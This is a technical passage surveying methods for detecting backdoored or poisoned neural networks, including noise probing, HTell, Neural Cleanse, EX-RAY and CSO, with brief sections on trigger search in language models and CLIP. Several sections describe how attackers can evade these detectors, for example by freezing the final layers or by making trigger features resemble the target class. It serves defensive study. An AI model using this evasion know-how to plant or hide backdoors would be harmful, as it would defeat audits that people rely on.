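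Max pooling over larger groups raises γ, and so does leaving pixel values between 0 and 1 instead of centring them on zero. Extra layers amplify the bias but can't create it. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) found that an untrained network's predictions are spread evenly across classes when normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network, come after the activation function. Placing them before it, which is common practice, often makes the predictions lopsided.

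Training removes most of this bias, at least on real images. If a dataset has C classes of equal size, then

accuracy ≤ 1 − (largest share of images given to one class − 1/C)

A ten-class network with 95% accuracy can't assign more than 15% of the real images to any one class. This limit doesn't apply to noise, so a preference for one class could persist there. The class that an untrained network favours varies with its random starting weights, so someone with the training data could retrain the network from new ones. If it favoured the same class again, the cause would more likely be in the data.

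### A million noise images

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then gave it a million images of pure noise. It labelled most of them "8". Borji and Lin suggest this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits.

They also averaged the noise images that the network had assigned to each class. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits, so the network had been responding to chance resemblances. But the network classified the average for 8 as a 2. Perhaps "8" was partly a default label for noise that didn't resemble any particular digit, although averaging so many images would also obscure a real pattern.

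A test on ImageNet classifiers mixed stripe-like patterns at random to make a million images and ran them through seven standard pretrained networks. ResNet152 assigned no images to 564 of its 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet gave all million images the same label. The images measured 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks had trained on images of 224 by 224, which may have made the results more extreme. Even so, a strong preference for one class under noise does not prove poisoning. A detector has to show that the preference is stronger than in comparable clean networks, or different in kind.

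### Five kinds of probe

Detectors differ in what they feed to the network and where they feed it in.

| What the tester feeds in | What the response measures |
|---|---|
| Noise images | Which class the whole network falls back on when an image has no content |
| Real images with added noise | How much noise it takes to overwhelm the content, and which class then takes over |
| Noise added inside every hidden layer | Which class wins once the input no longer matters |
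| Noise fed straight to the last layers | How much of feature space each class occupies |
| Real but unfamiliar images, pushed towards the known classes | How easily a small change makes the network confident about an object of no known class |

The strength of the noise matters as much as the place. Suppose a tester feeds noise centred on zero straight to the last layer of the three-class network in the plane. Class 3 has either a raised bias of 0.6 or a weight vector of double length, and receives these shares of the noise:

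| Standard deviation of the noise | Raised bias | Longer weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 1 | 48% | 39% |
| 100 | 33% | 39% |

Faint noise makes the raised bias obvious, but strong noise hides it completely because the class then receives 33% of predictions, which is an even share. Two testers using different noise strengths could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network. The longer weight vector gives the same modest excess at every strength.

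### Raising the noise step by step

Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, add noise to images in increasing amounts. They call this titration, after the method in chemistry of adding a solution slowly until a reaction occurs. At each noise level they compute

T = (noisy images whose largest class probability exceeds 0.95) / (all noisy images)

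A network should become less confident as noise obscures an image. The backdoored networks tested became more confident instead, because they assigned the noisy images to the backdoor's target class. On CIFAR-10, a clean ResNet gave confident labels to 19% of noise images at the chosen noise level, while five backdoored versions did so for 94% to 99.9%. Pure noise gave almost the same scores as noisy photographs, so the test needs no data. It takes less than two seconds per network.

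The pull towards the target appears only when the noise is fairly strong, enough that the network no longer responds in proportion to it. A small amount of noise raises a logit as often as it lowers it, so the average change is zero.

The experiments are less convincing as a test of a working detector. They include only one clean network for each combination of design and dataset. Erichson and colleagues also chose the noise level for each combination by looking at where the clean and backdoored curves differed, which an auditor with only one suspect network could not do. In another experiment, a clean ResNet responded strongly to noise early in training and less strongly later. A clean but poorly trained network could therefore look as if it had a backdoor.

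### Noise in every layer

In Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, the tester adds noise to the output of every activation function. Its variance is 10,000, which is so large that the original input stops mattering and each network settles into its own fixed distribution of labels. In backdoored networks, nearly all the labels were the target class. Ren and Li summarise the distribution in a "benign score":

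benign score = (1 − p_max) × s_rest / s_all

Here p_max is the share of the most common label, s_all is the standard deviation of all the classes' shares, and s_rest is the standard deviation without the most common label. Clean networks had average scores of 0.31 to 0.58 on three datasets, with ten networks in each average. Across five attacks, no average for backdoored networks exceeded 0.10. With a threshold chosen to fit these results, the method detected every backdoor.

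The formula doesn't measure balance as intended. Ren and Li say a score of 1 means a uniform distribution, but a uniform distribution makes both standard deviations zero, which leaves the score undefined. A network that assigned 10.9% of labels to one class and 9.9% to each of the other nine would score 0, the same as a badly backdoored one. The score worked in their tests only because the clean networks were quite uneven.

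It also worked poorly on small networks. In a series of traffic-sign networks with the same patch backdoor, the score rose from 0.003 with nine convolutional layers to 0.015 with eight, 0.066 with seven and 0.253 with six. The six-layer network's score is close to the 0.31 of the clean CIFAR-100 networks. Ren and Li argue that a network needs spare capacity before a backdoor can take over its output in this way.

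### Searches that start from noise

A tester can also use noise as a starting point and alter it to bring out whatever the network responds to most. Wang and colleagues, who compared single-input and universal perturbations in DL-TND, designed a companion detector, DF-TND, that needs no data. It starts from a noise image and looks for a pattern and mask that maximise

Σ_i a_i h_i(x') − λ ‖m‖₁, with every a_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i a_i = 1

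where x' is the altered image, h_i(x') is one of its features, and the last term penalises a large mask. Because the weights a_i must add up to 1, the maximum puts all the weight on whichever feature the search can drive highest. The search has no target class. Only afterwards does the detector check how far each logit has risen on average, and it flags class k if the rise exceeds a threshold.

DF-TND assumes that a backdoor makes some features respond unusually strongly, and that this response leads directly to the target class. In backdoored networks, its search often recreated the trigger's shape, though sometimes in another colour or position. The patterns it found in clean networks looked like random noise. Starting from random images, DF-TND had an AUC of 0.99 on a small sample of ten backdoored and ten clean networks.

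*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) checks each class separately for a backdoor. It starts from several random images and adjusts each one to maximize the gap between that class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. The largest gap it finds is the class's maximum margin. An outlier test then checks whether any class's maximum margin differs unusually from the others. A class with a backdoor should stand out because its trigger has to outweigh whatever else an image shows.

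Because MM-BD compares classes within one network, it avoids some of the calibration that other detectors need. It uses no clean images or clean networks and assumes nothing about the form of the trigger, although the attack must have a high success rate. Its test also depends on the other classes being alike, so it could flag a clean network with one naturally distinctive class or miss a network with several poisoned classes.

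### Unfamiliar images

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents TRODO, a method that starts from real images that belong to none of the classes. A good classifier should have low confidence in every label for such an image. The researchers argue that poisoning creates "blind spots", regions far from the normal training data where the network is still confident. They also argue that a small change to an unfamiliar image should move it into a blind spot more easily in a poisoned network than in a clean one.

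The detector works as follows:

1. Collect unfamiliar images. If some clean training images are available, distort them severely. Otherwise, distort photographs from another dataset.
2. Record the largest class probability for each image.
3. Run ten steps of PGD to raise that probability, whichever class it belongs to.
4. Average the rise over all the images, and flag the network if the average exceeds a threshold.

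The perturbation limit and the threshold both come from a clean network. The limit is the smallest one that raises the average confidence on that network to 0.5, and the threshold comes from the distribution of confidence increases on the same network.

On a collection of ResNet18 networks, half of them backdoored with a single target class, TRODO correctly identified whether a network was backdoored 90.7% of the time with some clean training images and 79.4% without any. For CIFAR-10 networks, its accuracy was 96.8% with photographs similar to the training data and 78.7% with pictures of clothing. An image that resembles the known classes lies closer to a boundary, so a small perturbation has more effect.

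TRODO did less well on TrojAI's networks, where its accuracy ranged from 86.2% in an early round to 61.3% in the latest one tested. About half of those networks were backdoored, so guessing would give roughly 50%. TRODO also can't identify the poisoned class, because it counts a rise in confidence for any label as a sign of a backdoor.

### HTell

HTell, the detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feeds noise straight to the last layers and does no searching at all. Its steps are:

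1. Pass 32 random noise images through the earlier layers and look at the range of the resulting features.
2. If the features are never negative, as after a ReLU, draw probes whose coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1. If the features take both signs, draw Gaussian probes centred on zero, with a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest value observed.
3. Feed the probes to the last layers and average the probability r_c that each class receives.
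4. If the largest r_c exceeds a threshold τ, report a backdoor and name that class as the target.

The detector makes an exception for SqueezeNet, using Gaussian probes even though the network's features are never negative. For PreactResNet18, it replaces the average with the square root of the sum of squared probabilities, which gives more weight to a few strong responses.

A short calculation shows what the probes pick up. If the last layer is linear and every coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, the average logit of class c is

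½ Σ_i w_{c,i} + b_c

With uniform probes, a class benefits from a higher bias or from weights with a larger sum. Poisoned training tends to increase that sum, because each stamped image adds a multiple of its features to the target class's weights, and those features are never negative after a ReLU. With Gaussian probes, the weights' contributions cancel out on average, so a class benefits from a higher bias or a longer weight vector instead. This is why detection depends on the kind of probe. On VGG16, uniform probes detected 98.7% of backdoors with no false alarms, while Gaussian probes detected 75.0% and wrongly flagged 12.5% of clean networks. On EfficientNet, Gaussian probes were better.

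HTell needs examples of both clean and backdoored networks before it can test a new one. The researchers used a calibration set of 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the probes, the response measure and the threshold for each design. They picked the threshold that caught the most backdoors while flagging fewer than 5% of clean networks. This threshold, τ, can be quite low. In one experiment with a ten-class task it was 0.179, less than twice the equal share of 0.1 per class.

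In the main test, HTell flagged 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and 2.11% of 426 clean ones (nine false alarms). It took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per network on a graphics card and about 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

These rates depend on having suitable networks for calibration, and according to the paper, the settings are hard to choose for a new design. A further experiment partly addresses this by ranking a mixed collection of networks by score, which requires no threshold. The average precision, which is high when the backdoored networks come first in the ranking, was above 91% for every mixture and design tested. An auditor can use such a ranking to decide which networks to inspect first, but not to determine whether a single network is safe.

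### Does poisoning enlarge the target's region?

Most of these detectors assume that poisoning enlarges the target class's region. But a backdoor can also work when the last layer is unaltered, as in the three-class network.

When the last layer does change, it can change in several ways. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared poisoned CIFAR-10 networks of several designs in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, and no single number identified the target class in all of them. In some networks, the target class's weights had clearly risen. In a ResNet18 with a blended trigger, these weights had not clearly risen, but the target class had the highest bias. In two PreactResNet18 networks, the main sign was a long tail of unusually low weights.

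The HTell researchers tested the assumption with an attack of their own. They trained a clean network, froze its last layers, and trained the remaining layers on poisoned data. HTell detected only 10.7% of the resulting CIFAR-10 networks and 5.0% of the traffic-sign networks. The attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point and didn't weaken the trigger. Poisoning commonly enlarges a region in the last layers, but an attacker can avoid this with little loss of accuracy.

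When the researchers fed the probes in one block earlier, detection rose to 92.1% and 89.3%. The poisoning had apparently left a similar distortion there. An attacker who knew about this change could try freezing that block too, but the backdoor might then be harder to plant because fewer layers would be left to train.

### Backdoors that random probes should miss

A source-specific backdoor needs a smaller region of feature space than an ordinary one. Suppose the attacker of the three-class network wants the trigger to turn class 1 into class 3 without affecting class 2, and so adds triggered class 2 images with their correct labels to the training data. Class 3 then has to expand only to feature vectors that combine the trigger with class 1, so fewer random probes will fall in the added region.

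There is little evidence on such attacks. The HTell paper describes none of the attacks it tests as source-specific. The closest is LOTUS, which divides the poisoned images into groups and gives each group its own trigger. HTell detected 43 of 44 LOTUS networks, but the triggers still shared one target class, which could gain room from all of them. MM-BD should handle attacks with few source classes more easily, because its search needs to find only one input with a very large margin, and Wang and colleagues report that it works for any number of source classes.

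Borji and Lin tested an attack that was close to source-specific. They stamped a small cross-shaped patch on half of the 0s in a digit dataset and relabelled those images as 1. When they averaged the noise images that the trained network assigned to each class, the location of the patch stood out. The same method worked on two other networks. But they poisoned half of the source class each time, and the training data included no patched images from other classes with their correct labels, so the networks could have learned a trigger that also works on other classes.

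All-to-all backdoors give every class a similar gain, so there may be no favoured class to find. On the networks that Mirzaei and colleagues tested, MM-BD's accuracy was 79.3% for single-target attacks but 48.7% for all-to-all attacks, which is no better than guessing. TRODO's accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 87.5%, as expected of a test that doesn't look for a single class.

For these attacks, HTell instead uses a variant that compares the whole list of class responses with the average list for clean networks. It flagged 693 of 700 all-to-all networks and 8 of 210 clean ones. For clean-label attacks, where the standard test may also find no clear peak, the variant flagged 86 of 88 backdoored networks and 3 of 30 clean ones. It can't name a target class, and because it reacts to any departure from the usual pattern, it might also flag a clean network trained in an unusual way.

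Poisoning fewer images should weaken the signs of a backdoor. Mirzaei's group proved, for linear networks and an approximation of two-layer ones, that the weakness TRODO tests for grows at least in proportion to the ratio of poisoned to clean images multiplied by the size of the trigger. In tests on patch backdoors in three sizes of ResNet, HTell caught all 48 networks with 10% poisoning, 46 of 48 with 5%, and 43 of 48 with 1%.

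DF-TND's AUC fell much further, from 0.99 with 10% poisoning to 0.70 with 0.5%. But at 0.5% the trigger worked only 30% of the time, so many of the missed backdoors were weak. Attacks that succeed with little poisoning are the harder case. A patch attack described earlier worked every time with 0.5% of the data poisoned, which is below the lowest rate in HTell's experiment.

Unequal class sizes could mislead a detector. A class with many training images may occupy more of feature space in a clean network and cause a false alarm, while a rare class may occupy more of it after poisoning and still look ordinary. The traffic-sign dataset has classes of very unequal size, and the HTell researchers used every class as a target. Their detector still caught 99.27% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3 of 175 clean ones. An auditor who calibrated it on networks trained with equal class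 sizes might not do as well.

Poisoning also creates class imbalance. Relabelling 10% of CIFAR-10 gives the target class about twice as many training images as any other, so HTell may partly be detecting class size at that rate. Class size can't be the full explanation, because 1% poisoning enlarges the target class by only about a tenth and HTell still caught most of those networks. HTell also caught all 64 networks in a test where the attacker edited a finished model's weights without using any training images.

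## How do detectors find a poisoned class by rebuilding its trigger?

Trigger reconstruction searches for a pattern that would push real images into a particular class. Random probes can show that a network favours a class, but not which pattern would do this. The detector treats each class in turn as a possible target and looks for the smallest pattern that sends most images there. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

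### Neural Cleanse

Most later detectors of this kind build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It needs the finished network and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but not the training data. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern d that

minimise average of −log p_t((1 − m) x + m · d) + λ Σ_i m_i

The first term is the one Tao and colleagues used to search for natural triggers. The second adds up the mask values, so it roughly counts the pixels the pattern replaces. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the model still classifies more than 99% of the images as class t.

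If a planted trigger sends every image to class t, the smallest pattern that does so can't be larger than that trigger. Attackers usually keep triggers small to avoid notice. The other classes have no planted trigger, so they should need larger patterns.

Once every class has a mask size, Neural Cleanse looks for an outlier:

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. One extreme value hardly affects it. The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

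Suppose the ten classes of a network have mask sizes of 78, 80, 85, 88, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100 and 20. The median is 89. The sizes differ from it by 11, 9, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 and 69, and the median of these differences is 7.5. The last class therefore scores 69 / (1.4826 × 7.5) = 6.2, and Neural Cleanse flags it.

If the 20 were 55 instead, as it might be in a clean model with a natural backdoor, the median and the MAD would stay the same, and the last class would score 34 / 11.1 = 3.1. Neural Cleanse would flag it too, although nobody poisoned the model. The test measures how easy a class is to enter compared with the others, but it doesn't show why.

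A stricter cut-off can miss real backdoors. Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned networks and the clean version of each. All the clean networks scored below 2 and all the poisoned ones above 3. One poisoned face-recognition network scored only 3.9, so a cut-off of 4 would clear the false alarm in the example but miss that backdoor.

Chance can also produce a small mask. If mask sizes in a clean ten-class network followed a bell curve, at least one class would fall more than two standard deviations below the median about 21% of the time. The face-recognition network had 1,283 classes, one per person, and Neural Cleanse flagged 23 clean classes along with the poisoned one. A bell curve would put about 29 classes beyond the cut-off, so chance could explain these alarms. Wang and colleagues instead call the 23 classes more vulnerable than the rest and see the alarms as useful warnings. The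 clean version of the network had no classes beyond the cut-off, so the poisoning may have affected more than its target.

### What the search recovers

The rebuilt pattern doesn't always match the trigger the attacker planted. For simple patches, it appeared in the right place and was usually a little smaller. On the digit network, for example, the rebuilt mask had a size of 12, compared with 16 for the planted square. The match was much worse on two face-recognition networks whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular internal neurons. In one, the planted square had a size of 3,481, but Neural Cleanse found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image.

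Both patterns exploit the same weakness, and the search keeps the smaller one. This helps detection, because the target class stands out more, but it makes repair harder. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class, one run of the search found only one. It took three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

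Large triggers weaken the outlier test. In a traffic-sign network with images of 32 by 32 pixels, the target class was no longer an outlier once the square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14. The limit depends on how large a pattern it takes to make the network assign other images to a clean class. In the face-recognition network, Neural Cleanse still detected triggers covering 39% of the image.

The search can also be slow, because it runs once per class. It took 5.2 hours on the network with 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping early for all but the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of 100 others.

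### One source class at a time

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the classifier assign images from every other class to it. If a backdoor makes the classifier label only cars as trucks, its trigger may not work on cats or ships, so the search has to find a larger pattern for "truck" and may miss the backdoor.

Xiang's pairwise search avoids this problem. For each source class s and target class t, it finds the smallest perturbation v that satisfies

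(share of class s images for which f(x + v) = t) ≥ π

where π is a high fraction chosen in advance. In a clean network, a perturbation that moves a whole class usually has to be much larger than one that moves a single image. A planted trigger breaks this rule for the pairs that the attacker chose. The method makes no assumption about how many source classes there are or where in the image the pattern lies.

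Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, and 1,000 classes give 999,000. With more pairs, more small perturbations occur by chance. If an ordinary pair had a 1% chance of needing a perturbation as small as the one observed, and the pairs were independent, the smallest of 90 would be that small with probability 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Xiang therefore uses an order-statistic p-value, which is the probability that the smallest perturbation across all pairs would be at least this small without an attack. The method also corrects for classes that the network often confuses on clean images, since a small perturbation between cats and dogs is little evidence of poisoning.

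Wang and colleagues suggest the same change to Neural Cleanse. The change worked on a digit network with a backdoor between one pair of classes. They also propose dividing the source classes into groups to reduce the number of searches.

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by keeping it from spreading to other source classes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* describes an attack that does this by also stamping the trigger on images from those classes and keeping their correct labels. This attack was substantially harder to detect than the usual backdoor attack.

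### Two classes, or several targets

An outlier test needs a population of normal classes, so it can't work with only two classes, such as "healthy" and "diseased". If the two mask sizes are a and b, the median lies halfway between them, and both sizes are |a − b| / 2 away from it. The MAD is therefore also |a − b| / 2, and both classes score 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67, whatever their sizes.

Poisoning several classes causes a similar problem. If masks of size 20 replace the four smallest in the ten-class example, those four classes each still score 4.7. With five such classes, the median falls to 55 and every poisoned class scores 0.67. In practice the test can fail when a smaller share of classes is poisoned. In a traffic-sign network with 43 classes, Neural Cleanse had trouble flagging the poisoned classes once there were more than eight, even though its search still rebuilt the correct trigger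 for each one.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, avoid comparing classes. Their detector works as follows for a possible target class t:

1. Take a clean image from the other class and find the smallest perturbation that changes its label.
2. Apply that perturbation to the other clean images of the same class and note which of them also change label.
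3. Repeat from new random starting points until four searches in a row add no new images to the list.
4. Record the share of the other images on the list.
5. Average this share over all the starting images, and flag class t if the average exceeds 1/2.

The average is the expected transferability, or ET. The threshold of 1/2 comes from considering two random images, X and Y. Either each image's perturbation works on the other, or neither does, or only one does. Since ET counts the one-way cases half the time,

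ET = P(both work) + ½ P(only one works) = ½ + ½ [P(both work) − P(neither works)]

In a clean network, a perturbation made for one image usually fails on another. Expected transferability (ET) measures how often a perturbation made for one image in a pair also works on the other. If neither perturbation works for 70% of pairs, only one works for 25%, and both work for 5%, ET is 0.175. In a network with a backdoor, the search should find something like the trigger for every image. If both perturbations work for 90% of pairs, only one works for 5%, and neither works for 5%, ET is 0.925.

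The paper proves that ET equals 1 when a trigger works on every image and is no longer than ε, the amount by which a search result may exceed the true minimum. A real trigger can be much longer than ε. The search may then find an ordinary single-input perturbation instead, which is often short and specific to one image, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method works on real networks.

The experiments are more encouraging. Xiang and colleagues built two-class tasks from six image datasets and used 20 clean images per class. With one threshold throughout, the detector found every planted target in 136 of 145 networks poisoned with faint additive patterns and in 103 of 105 poisoned with patches. On 145 clean networks, the search for additive patterns raised no false alarms, but the search for patches raised 14. Natural patch triggers may explain some of these, since a small patch that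 moves most images of one class into the other would also produce a high ET.

The method extends to more than two classes by treating all classes except the possible target as one. On CIFAR-10, the highest ET of any class was 0.91 with one planted backdoor, 0.92 with two and 0.87 with three, compared with 0 in a clean network. The number of targets made little difference because the detector judges each class separately. However, each figure comes from only one network.

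### Triggers that aren't patches

A mask over pixels can describe a white square but not a slight warping of the whole image, because which pixels warping changes, and how, depends on the picture. A search restricted to fixed pixel patterns may therefore find nothing unusual.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, present FeatureRE, which looks for the trigger's effect on the network's features instead. It relies on the idea that a successful trigger sets certain features to nearly the same values in every image, and that these values decide the label whatever the other features are. For an image with features h, the method replaces some of them:

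h' = (1 − m) h + m · q

The mask m now selects features, and q holds their new values. FeatureRE searches for values that make the classifier assign h' to class t. It also trains a small image-altering network whose outputs produce those values. Without this second network, the search could choose values that no image produces.

Three limits keep the result close to a plausible trigger. The altered image must resemble the original, the selected features must vary little between altered images, and the mask can cover at most about 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if setting the selected features in this way sends more than 80% of images to class t. Like ET, FeatureRE uses a fixed threshold, so one poisoned class doesn't make another harder to detect.

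With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE correctly classified an average of 93% of networks as clean or backdoored. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 98% for patches and 93% for both WaNet and colour filters. In a test of all-to-all backdoors, it correctly classified 18 of 20 networks.

An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can weaken the pattern it relies on. When the researchers added a training penalty that mixed the trigger's features with ordinary ones, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%. However, the attacked network's accuracy on clean images was 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary patch backdoor, and the trigger worked slightly less often.

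The same group's next method searches for the kind of change as well as the change itself. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write an altered image as

x' = Q( (1 − m) · P(x) + m · d )

The network P converts the image into another representation, and Q converts it back. If P and Q leave the image unchanged, the formula describes an ordinary patch. If P separates out the colour tones, for example, a fixed change in that representation can act as a colour filter. The search adjusts P, Q, m and d together, while keeping Q(P(x)) close to x and the altered image similar to the original. The trigger must also work when the features it doesn't control come from another image.

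That last requirement raised the average success rate of the rebuilt triggers from 65% to 94% over eight attacks on one network design. Across all the designs tested, the average was 95.6%. On a ResNet18 poisoned with WaNet, UNICORN's rebuilt trigger succeeded 99.95% of the time, compared with 61.9% for Neural Cleanse.

Those rates come from poisoned networks and measure how well the search rebuilds a working trigger. A more flexible search can also find more working triggers in clean networks, even when the triggers are patches. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a scanner called ABS on 552 clean networks from one round of TrojAI. ABS uses the behaviour of internal neurons to identify likely target classes before it searches. When it could use patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the networks. The planted triggers in that round ranged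 from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a lower limit reduces false alarms but misses the larger triggers.

Some triggers also can't be naturally described as a pattern. *DeBackdoor* (2025) tests its detector on a semantic attack in which the network misclassifies rams only if they are standing in a green meadow. The trigger is already part of the scene, so the attacker doesn't add anything to the photograph.

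### Comparing the trigger with the two classes

A small trigger can be planted, or it can exist because two classes are naturally close. To help distinguish these cases, *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) compares trigger sizes in both directions. It argues that naturally close classes should have small triggers both ways, whereas planting a trigger from class A to class B makes a small trigger sufficient only in that direction. The detector therefore favours pairs where the trigger from A to B is much smaller than the trigger from B to A.

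The test takes little compute, but clean networks can be asymmetric too. A class with widely varying images may be easy to leave and hard to enter, as in the example with two Gaussian clouds. An attacker could also plant a backdoor in each direction to make the trigger sizes match.

EX-RAY compares the features that the trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If a natural trigger turns one traffic sign into another, it probably imitates the symbol that distinguishes them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a clean network had two signs that were both blue octagons, and the trigger that ABS found looked like the symbol in the middle of the target sign. In another network, the planted trigger was a purple polygon, which had little to do with the difference between the source and target signs.

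EX-RAY works on a trigger that another scanner has already found:

1. Choose an internal layer, and find the smallest set of features whose exchange swaps the labels of clean images from the source and target classes. Call its mask M₁.
2. Do the same for clean source images and the same images with the trigger. Call this mask M₂.
3. Measure how much the two masks overlap. If they share enough features, treat the trigger as natural.

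In step 1, copying the selected features from target images into source images must make the classifier output the target label, and copying them from source images into target images must make it output the source label. Both directions are necessary because a trigger can work by hiding evidence for the source class instead of adding evidence for the target. On one clean network, masks computed using only one direction shared just one entry, while masks computed using both overlapped heavily.

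The rule in step 3 is

Σ_i min(M₁,ᵢ , M₂,ᵢ) > β × min(Σ_i M₁,ᵢ , Σ_i M₂,ᵢ)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose that a layer has five features and that the third and fifth separate the two classes, so M₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with M₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8) overlaps with it by 1.8, which is all of the smaller mask. A trigger with M₂ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2) overlaps by only 0.2, or 10% of the smaller mask, so it looks planted. If the overlap is too low, EX-RAY also tries each mask in the other's role. The trigger still counts as natural if the intended labels appear more than 80% of the time.

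The filter removed most false alarms on TrojAI's networks, but it also cleared some poisoned ones:

| Scanner and trigger | Poisoned networks flagged, before and after EX-RAY | Clean networks flagged, before and after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, polygons (round 2) | 180 → 127 | 332 → 73 of 552 |
| ABS, polygons (round 2) | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| ABS, colour filters (round 2) | 260 → 204 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
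| ABS, polygons (round 4) | 137 → 105 | 355 → 53 of 504 |

With Neural Cleanse, EX-RAY eliminated 78% of the false alarms and 29% of the correct detections. This trade is worthwhile if clean networks are common and false alarms are a serious problem, but less so if missing a backdoor would be dangerous, because EX-RAY can't recover backdoors that the original scanner missed.

EX-RAY also makes it practical to search for large triggers made of ordinary objects. In one attack on CIFAR-10, a combination of a car and an aeroplane made the network classify an image as a bird. ABS detected all five poisoned networks but also flagged all 20 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to four and still caught all five backdoors. One rebuilt trigger contained wheels, which are not among the features that distinguish birds from other classes.

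The comparison fails when the attacker's trigger resembles the target. In one poisoned network, the source and target signs differed mainly in border color (red or white), and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. EX-RAY made the opposite error with two nearly identical signs, where almost any small disturbance could change the label. ABS found a trigger that looked like neither sign, so EX-RAY classified it as planted.

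An attacker can create such a resemblance on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a network so that images with the trigger produced internal features like those of real target images. When they made this attack as strong as they could while keeping the network usable, EX-RAY detected the poisoned network but also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. The attack lowered the poisoned network's accuracy on clean images from 89% to 82%, which might make a buyer suspicious.

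Retraining a network to ignore a trigger can also help show whether the network was poisoned. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 networks to ignore the triggers they had found. The average size of the smallest trigger grew from 19 to 97 in the poisoned networks, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. A planted response is easier to remove because the network doesn't need it for ordinary images. Ten networks are too few to set a threshold for telling poisoned networks from clean ones.

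### Searching outside the class's own features

EX-RAY evaluates a trigger after the search has finished, while *Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (CSO) steers the search away from natural features from the start. CSO uses the fact that the classifier can be made to assign images to a clean class only through that class's own features, whereas a poisoned class also has the trigger.

In the three-class network in the plane, with the third coordinate u that the trigger switches on, poisoning changed w₃ to (−0.5, −0.87, 2). If a detector searches for the highest logit that a feature vector of length 1 can produce for each class, it gets the length of that class's weight vector, which is 1 for classes 1 and 2 and 2.24 for class 3. But if class 1 naturally has strong features and its weight vector is (2.5, 0, 0), its highest logit is 2.5, and it looks more suspicious than the poisoned class.

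If we restrict the search for each class to directions perpendicular to that class's clean features, the highest logit falls to 0 for classes 1 and 2, because their weight vectors contain only clean features. For class 3 it is still 2, all from the trigger.

The paper proves this for linear classifiers in which a clean class's weight vector is a sum of its own training examples. Ordinary training also subtracts features of other classes, so in a real network the clean classes' values should shrink, but not always to zero.

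For deep networks, CSO uses a few clean images to find the features that identify each class. The network must recognise the class from these features and fail to recognise it without them. CSO then penalises the search when the altered image's features point in the same direction as the class's own. Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and Xiang's pairwise search can all include this penalty.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors* reports that CSO improved several detectors on three image datasets. CSO should reduce false alarms on distinctive classes and help reveal weak backdoors that such classes would otherwise hide. A trigger that shares features with its target class, like the red polygon, should remain hard to detect, because the penalty would steer the search away from it.

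Searching for triggers in language models requires a similar precaution. The word "awful" pushes any competent sentiment classifier towards labelling a film review "negative", so a search for short trigger phrases will find it even in a clean model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that the search has to exclude words with a strong natural link to the target response. Its method does this with a few clean prompts instead of an explicit list of forbidden words.

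### Models that connect images and text

CLIP is an OpenAI model, trained on images paired with captions, that many other systems build on. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for words. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the class name whose vector is closest to the picture's.

A company can adapt CLIP to its own classes by prompt tuning, which trains a few extra vectors to accompany the class names and leaves both encoders unchanged. If the company outsources this work, the contractor could plant a backdoor in those vectors. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) argues that existing detectors would miss such a backdoor, because it shifts the text vectors and hardly affects the image vectors. Like Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector rebuilds a perturbation for each class and names the target class if it finds a backdoor. It searches with out-of-distribution images,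 so the company needs no pictures of its own classes.

A text encoder has no fixed list of classes to search through, and its trigger may be a word. A vocabulary of V words or word fragments gives V^k possible triggers of length k, so trying them all is impractical. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead inserts a vector near the beginning of each text and adjusts it by gradient descent.

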